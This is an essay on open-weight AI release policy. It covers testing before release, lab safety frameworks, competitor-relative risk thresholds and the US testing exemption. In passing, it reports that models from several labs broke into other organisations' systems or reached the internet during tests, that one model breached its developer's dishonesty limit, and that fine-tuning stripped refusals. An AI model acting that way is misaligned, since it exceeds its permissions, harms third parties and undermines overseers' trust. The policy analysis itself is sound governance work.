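The letter is less clear about when protections should begin. Its signatories want them "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are released. If a laboratory test showing that a model can cause harm is enough for the signatories, they could support a release criterion. If they mean harm that has already happened, the evidence will come after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

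A more practical defence is that few people could run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own machines. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that people who want to misuse a large model have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to US law.

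MacCarthy, however, uses this to argue that the government should test open models and ban the ones that fail. He thinks a ban could work because large models depend on these services, though he accepts that servers and companies abroad would be harder to reach. Hardware costs also do little to stop a government or a rich criminal group, and they offer no protection against the misuse of small models. Hedlin notes that some open models run on a personal device, and the capable Qwen3.8-27B is one of them.

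The best argument against insisting on written criteria is that a document doesn't prove a company is careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most detailed frameworks, yet in 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, both companies found out only days or weeks later. Meta has a framework too. MacCarthy reports that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's mistake, then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public.

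A company with no published policy may well be more careful than one with a long policy, but publishing a limit gives outsiders a standard to check its releases against. Readers could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken xAI's limit on dishonesty only because xAI had published both the limit and the model's score.

### Why the conditions should come first

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he disagreed with parts of the letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

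Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks open weights may increase the second danger because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can easily monitor use, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

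He therefore wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He does not assume that every open model would fail, and he mentions research on training methods that might make open weights safer.

Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, in some markets, competition. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it would help attackers more, because someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

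A strong argument for testing models before release is that nobody can recall published weights, so waiting a few weeks for a test usually does much less harm than a mistake would.

Testing an open model is useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards, because the result of an adversarial fine-tuning test doesn't depend on whether the safeguards survive. This is a better reply to people who call such testing pointless than the one MacCarthy gives, which is that people can also strip safety features from closed models through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave the features out.

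But a developer could follow all of this advice in private. The case for writing the conditions down in advance depends on how easily people can adjust a standard after seeing the result.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but hacking tests are unreliable enough that it has a 30% chance of passing any one of them. If the developer names one test beforehand, it will wrongly clear the model 30% of the time. If it runs five tests and then decides which one matters most, it can clear the model whenever at least one result is good:

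**1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83**

Trusting the most reassuring of the five tests raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model from 30% to 83%. Staff can do this without lying, simply by finding good reasons to trust that test. The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Results from real tests of one model tend to agree, so the increase would be smaller, but staff would be just as tempted to rely on the most reassuring one.

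Developers can choose a convenient baseline in the same way. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this approach sensible on its face in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but object that it relied on a moving target and internal frameworks, with no outside oversight. OpenAI may have reached the right answer, and it tested far more thoroughly than most developers appear to have. But a company can easily stretch a word like "substantially" if it decides what the word means after seeing the scores.

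A private document with a reliable date could prevent this, since the company would know what it had promised itself, but outsiders still wouldn't know. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, and Özcan and colleagues write that "we can only take their word for it". A hospital choosing between two developers that don't disclose their testing cannot tell which one ran the tests. This hurts the careful developer most, because it pays for the testing and gets no credit.

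It is reasonable to keep some details private, because an attacker could learn from the exact questions in a biology test, and a developer could train its model to pass a test it knows well. Neither reason justifies hiding which risks the developer considers, what score would stop a release or who makes the decision.

A written policy must also be able to block a release. Discussing the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on severe AI risks, the blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also let people upload any open model they like, whatever happens. A company policy has the same limitation. If a company publishes every model once it is old enough, a long description of its tests doesn't change the outcome.

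In the summer of 2026, American government testing did not make up for the lack of written release criteria. On 4 August, the White House told leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not go through its new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. MacCarthy understands the exemption to cover American open models too. CAISI can still examine an open model on its own initiative, as it did with Kimi K3, but developers do not have to wait for the result before publishing weights.

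### Do closed labs warn about risks that suit their business?

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could lose revenue when customers switch to free Chinese models. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, and others accused the company of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) claims in its full headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

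Amodei's proposals give the charge some support. Besides safety tests, he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation of American models. AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that both measures would protect the money Anthropic spends on training. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American labs to call for slower development just as cheaper open models were undercutting them. She believes the labs have both safety and commercial concerns.

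The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers. Palantir announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies, and later signed the letter. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed, but CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has advocated government guidance that would make it riskier for companies to use Chinese open models.

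Anthropic benefits from the claim that nobody can recall published weights, but the claim can still be true. Nvidia, Meta and Mistral concede in the letter that weights leave the developer's control, although this hurts their case. British government testers also found that V4 Pro's refusals were easy to bypass, so that claim does not depend on Anthropic's word. Amodei's prediction about biology has much less public evidence, so readers have more reason to consider his commercial interest.

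Companies' motives matter more when they write the rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the labs' safety views are sincere but warns against letting the labs form a "safety cartel". A closed lab could benefit from a test that open models can hardly pass. A developer that writes its own release criterion may instead be tempted to set a limit that its next model is sure to meet. Publishing the criterion lets others notice this, but the developer still controls the measurement unless an independent tester does it.

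### The Manhattan Institute's trade

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes combining independent tests with a duty to publish. It concerns American labs that want protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. Some labs also want to agree to slow down development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says courts might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation.

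Under the proposal, a lab claiming this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer want to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. They think American companies release open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around them.

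Musk's promise to open Grok 3 set a date but no test, which the evaluations would add. However, the proposal would not directly affect Mistral or the Chinese developers. It also needs models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that competitors could copy a lab's best work. Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that few models may meet all three conditions.

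One objection is that the schedule could put pressure on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with a different plan, which would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline. Such a test restrains developers only to the extent that the tester has the staff and tools to finish on time.

If five labs submit models at the same time to an evaluator with two teams, and each evaluation takes a team four weeks, the evaluator will have finished four models after eight weeks. If all five releases are scheduled for that day, someone has to decide whether to publish the fifth model untested or delay it.

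Gupta, Fuller and Speer require a model to pass evaluation first, so the release should wait for the result. But a lab could then delay giving away a valuable model by submitting it late or answering the evaluator's questions slowly, while keeping its antitrust protection. The rules would need to suspend that protection only when the lab causes the delay.

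## Do these releases weaken the restraint of labs that have frameworks?

Several labs' frameworks let them ease a safeguard, or judge a model less strictly, once a competitor has released something comparable. Chinese open models most clearly played a part in OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, though gpt-oss also passed a test that did not depend on them. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, but it cited competition among developers in general and did not single out open weights.

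### Where competitors enter the frameworks

Competitors can affect both the threshold and the response in a company's framework. The threshold defines how dangerous a model has to be before special rules apply, and the response specifies which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define some of their thresholds against baselines that a new release from DeepSeek or Moonshot doesn't change. In the 2025 texts that METR quotes, OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a world without generative AI.

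Other labs' open-weight releases could shift Meta's 2025 risk threshold, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a criminal could do the same thing with a model that anyone can download, Meta's model would no longer meet that test, even if it was just as dangerous as before. Meta has since adopted the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it applied to its hosted model Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the model both with the company's risk thresholds and with other models of similar ability. It is unclear how much risk Meta could justify with the second comparison.

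Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely, in February 2025, that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

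| Developer | Baseline for judging danger | What a competitor's release could change | Models mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for helping novices with biology and chemistry | The safeguards it requires | Hosted |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | Whether it follows its own protocols | Hosted, and private weights it guards from theft |
| Meta (2025 text) | What the model "uniquely" enables | The threshold itself | Hosted or open |
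| Anthropic | The best models of 2023, for novel biological and chemical weapons | Whether it goes ahead with a risky model | Hosted or internal |

OpenAI's last condition matters most when the competitor has published weights. A downloaded model has no service-layer safeguards, so OpenAI could greatly weaken the filters on a hosted model and still be more protective. But the condition also makes it hard for OpenAI to use the clause to justify publishing weights, because its open model would have about as little protection as the competitor's.

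### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not mention competitors. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0.

Anthropic gives its reasons in a later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one lab pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The lab that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

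GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes another justification, which is that a softer rule may produce more honest reports. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. The argument is plausible, but a company can also report a danger honestly and then do little about it.

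The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The July text is more complicated. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
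- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. The ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise.

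Once models reach that level, an open release could free Anthropic from both promises. The first depends on having a lead, and Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", so it could reasonably decide either way if open models are four to seven months behind. The second, to match everyone else, could end with a single careless release, because it no longer applies once one competitor with a highly capable model cannot show that the model is safe. Showing this would be especially hard for a developer that publishes the weights.

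Other parts of the policy depend less on what competitors do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and security, and says it expects to do so regardless of other companies' actions. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other models.

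In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It is unclear which part. If it was the threshold for automated research, the two promises about competitors now matter in practice.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old policy read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter has the better argument about what readers would have understood, because a right to amend a promise is different from a promise that applies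 only if others make it too.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly but thinks it makes future agreements harder, among labs and between labs and governments. This is a real problem, because a lab deciding whether to pause alongside Anthropic now has to consider how Anthropic behaved when its last commitment became inconvenient.

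### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI considered two questions before it published gpt-oss, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach a fixed limit, the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which depends on what other developers have published.

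In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model of this quality but not build one. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

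For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
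|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that textbooks seldom cover | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing faults in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

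SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so the last row covers only DeepSeek's model.

To make gpt-oss better at hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles, but the training made little difference. The model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain could have been chance, and no version of gpt-oss scored better than o3. In simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The retrained model failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as using its time poorly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that someone would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could try that many times on a private copy of software, but would probably set off alarms on a live network.

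OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, not with that of other open models. It therefore used the Chinese models to justify the release only on biological risk.

The comparison was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its Chinese competitors. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the competitors. This omission strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk, since the same training would probably have helped the Chinese models close some of the gap. But it also means nobody had measured how dangerous the baseline was. A release can add little risk either because it is harmless or because earlier releases were already harmful.

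### How much the Chinese models mattered to the decision

Wallace and colleagues write that the results, taken together, "contributed to our decision to release the model", but they do not say how much each comparison counted. They explain that OpenAI gave more attention than usual to how much gpt-oss would add to existing technology, because the company would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights.

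That reasoning is only partly convincing. The harm a release adds is worth knowing when a company cannot add filters later. But the company also has good reason to give more weight to absolute risk, because it cannot correct a mistake after release, whatever mistakes other developers have already made.

OpenAI did apply an absolute test, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. gpt-oss would still have passed that test if DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published nothing, although it would have been harder to argue that the release did not advance open models in biology, because the retrained version performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The Chinese releases therefore made the decision easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI abandoned a limit because of them.

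Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical levels without any single large step. They also think even small open models might reach High if abilities keep improving at a similar pace. OpenAI's fixed limit would then conflict with its comparison to models already public, because a new model could exceed the limit while adding little to what was available. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss does not show which of the two it would follow.

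### Muse Glimmer and the model Meta promised next

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse models, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It was Meta's first open-weight release in 16 months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it a score of 35 on a composite of ability tests, compared with 36 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 38 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

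If overall ability is a fair guide to danger, withholding Glimmer would have protected almost nobody, because people could already download slightly better models. Its danger in a particular area might not match its overall score, so this comparison does not replace a test, but it does make Glimmer a much easier case than gpt-oss.

Meta used the Chinese releases mainly to make a commercial and political argument. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, reports that Meta's chief executive published a 6,500-word essay with the model, criticising American restrictions that he thinks help foreign labs. Executives who fear losing developers to Qwen have a reason to publish more whatever their framework contains, and the framework restrains them only if it sets a limit that the next model might exceed.

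That next model, Muse Spark 1.2, may be a better test. On the same day, Meta promised to open its weights "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Spark 1.2 scored 57 on the same composite, 22 points above Glimmer, so the comparison with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B that makes Glimmer look harmless would not apply to it.

Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). This could be a valuable check, since the board would have less reason than the product team to approve a release. But Meta announced a timetable for Spark 1.2 at the same time. If the board can stop a release, the timetable should have depended on its decision.

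### How relative limits can raise each other

Two developers can each follow a rule that sounds cautious and together allow almost anything. On a hypothetical test of dangerous ability scored out of 100, the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. Company A publishes a model only if it is no more dangerous than the best open model, and Company B only if it is less dangerous than the best closed one. Company C owns the best closed model and publishes no weights.

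| Event | Best open model | Closed leader | Highest score A may publish | Highest score B may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 80 | 60 | 79 |
| B publishes a model scoring 79 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| C launches a model scoring 95 | 79 | 95 | 79 | 94 |
| B publishes a model scoring 94 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 |

The highest score at which Company A can publish a model has risen from 60 to 94, although its rule has not changed. Neither A nor B has considered whether a score of 94 is safe. If every developer had followed A's rule, the limit would have stayed at 60. Under B's rule, open models improve as C's models do, and A's limit rises with them.

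C may also contribute to the cycle. Once B has published a model scoring 79, C can argue that its own model adds little to what people can already download. C might then loosen its filters or use the argument to justify training the model that scores 95.

Each rule has a real counterpart. Moonshot aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, which is close to B's rule. DeepSeek's lowest tier resembles A's rule, because a model below the best open one faces the lightest conditions. OpenAI's clause on competitors would let it loosen a safeguard as C does, and Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure would let it use the same argument for going ahead. The procedure makes that slower and more visible, but the board and the trust could still agree to it.

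If a rule like A's tolerates small increases, the limit it sets can also rise by itself. The retrained gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests. If each new open release beat the last by that much, open models would gain 20 points in four to seven releases, and each developer could truthfully call its own increase small. The real increases may be smaller, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not DeepSeek's model.

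A fixed limit prevents this. If B also refused to publish anything above 75, the best open model would reach 75 and stay there however far C advanced. OpenAI's High level, which uses a 2021 baseline, worked this way for gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's baseline and Anthropic's comparison with 2023 models are also fixed. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as fixed limits too, though the published accounts apply them only to its two higher tiers.

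However, a fixed threshold only blocks the cycle if the response is also fixed. OpenAI can keep calling a model High by the standards of 2021 and still reduce the safeguards that a High model needs. A reader who checks only the thresholds would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's policy does not depend on competitors.

### Did the White House exempt Chinese open models?

A government test could set a fixed limit that no developer controls, but in August 2026 the White House left Chinese open models out of its new testing programme (Fung, 2026, *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, relaying a Bloomberg report).

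The report is accurate but easy to misread. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials described open-weight models in general as exempt for now and said they were considering whether to include them. The exemption therefore seems to cover American open models such as Muse Glimmer too. Outsiders cannot check the wording because the White House did not plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

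The programme is also voluntary, so Chinese developers did not escape a duty. It lets American companies submit closed models for review on agreed security terms. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese companies have little to gain from the White House's goodwill.

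The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so one procedure would not protect the public equally well in both cases. The difference is real, but it is a reason to test open models earlier and in another way. A reviewer can ask for changes to a hosted model after launch, whereas a review of open weights can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

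The exemption could weaken restraint among American labs more than Chinese ones. The programme covers hosted models but not published weights, so a lab choosing between the two would face less official scrutiny for publishing, which is harder to reverse. The effect is probably small while testing is voluntary, but it would grow if the government made tests compulsory and kept the exemption.

### What does withholding buy?

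The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models launched four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a leading lab that keeps its weights private delays public access to that ability by about four to seven months, until someone else releases a comparable open model.

When a lab's models trail the best open models, withholding their weights has roughly no safety benefit. This is the strongest argument that restraint is futile, and it applies to Muse Glimmer but not to a leading lab's model, where the decision determines whether attackers get that level of capability now or several months later.

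In hacking, those months could be very useful. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai found 1,097 flaws of medium or high severity in open-source projects. Suppose the projects could fix 60 of them a week, an invented rate:

| Head start | Flaws fixed | Share of the 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as Z.ai allowed | 120 | 11% |
| Four months (about 17 weeks) | 1,020 | 93% |
| Seven months (about 30 weeks) | 1,097 | 100%, with 11 weeks to spare |

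The spare weeks matter because a fix protects people only after they install it. A real programme would be less orderly, since maintainers would fix the easy flaws first and a new model would find more. But a well-funded organisation can do a lot in this time. Anthropic, whose staff few volunteer projects can match, had dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems by the end of November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

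Defenders also need to use the model during the delay, or at least receive its findings. If a lab withholds the model from everyone, defenders may be no better prepared when an open equivalent arrives. Offering the model to vetted organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, makes much better use of the time.

If leading labs also withhold the weights of every later generation, and open models stay four to seven months behind, defenders will always have the newer tools. Withholding would then be useful even though open models eventually catch up with each withheld model. The advantage disappears if open developers close the gap.

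A few months is likely to help less in biology, because most vaccines take longer than that to develop. Governments could use the time to improve detection or tighten checks on dangerous materials. Anthropic's July policy includes a plan to identify likely routes to a novel weapon and share advice with policymakers. But the figure of four to seven months comes from hacking tests and may not apply to biology.

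### What restraint costs the lab

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced a further delay. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's first training stage from November to January and paused general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

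Amodei put the American lead over Chinese competitors at 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so the same delay matters more in Anthropic's competition with OpenAI or Google than with Alibaba. Closed competitors are therefore likely to put more pressure on Anthropic's restraint than open Chinese models do.

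The November delay is some evidence against the fear behind Anthropic's policy change. In February, the company argued that it could not promise to slow down alone. Nine months later it did slow down, while Chinese developers were publishing strong models every few weeks. However, a voluntary six-week delay is easier than an open-ended promise, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was postponing training by more than a month, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November before the pause. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although an index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. These are good reasons to treat the delay as modest,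 but they do not show that the claim of a delay was false, and misleading investors could bring legal trouble.

### Did Chinese developers follow an example?

Restraint could also matter because other developers copy it. There is fairly good evidence that written policies spread this way. Zvi, reviewing Anthropic's assessment of its first policy, credits that policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with bringing the idea into state laws in California and New York. The Chinese industry's commitments of December 2024 also share some wording with the Seoul commitments.

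The events of late 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic restricted Mythos in the spring. In August, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, compared the model with Mythos 5 and promised a "trusted access" programme for its most sensitive functions, much as closed labs had done. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba then limited their models' hacking training, and DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December. The order of events, and especially Z.ai's choices, fit the idea that Chinese developers were learning from American ones.

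But the dates also make it less likely that Chinese developers were simply imitating Anthropic. DeepSeek's policy appeared three days after Amodei's November essay, too soon for the essay to have prompted a 12-page document with a new committee. Chinese developers also became more cautious in the months after Anthropic weakened its pledge. If they were copying Anthropic, they were following its handling of Mythos rather than its policy.

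Other causes could have produced the same sequence. Open models became much better at hacking during 2026, so every developer faced the same problem at about the same time. Chinese developers also had to consider the draft export rules and reports of attacks using DeepSeek's models. They might have acted the same way even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February.

American labs have not simply copied each other either. A few hours after Amodei announced his delay, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing that the industry adopt flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News. The outlet does not mention a matching delay by OpenAI.

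The gpt-oss tests give clearer evidence of whether developers follow another lab's example, because OpenAI published its method and hoped that others would use it. Within sixteen months, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI had recommended adversarial fine-tuning tests before any open release. Yet none of the large Chinese developers, nor Mistral or xAI, appears to have published such a test of its own weights. OpenAI had already developed the method, but no customer, regulator or internal rule made these developers run the test before releasing their weights.
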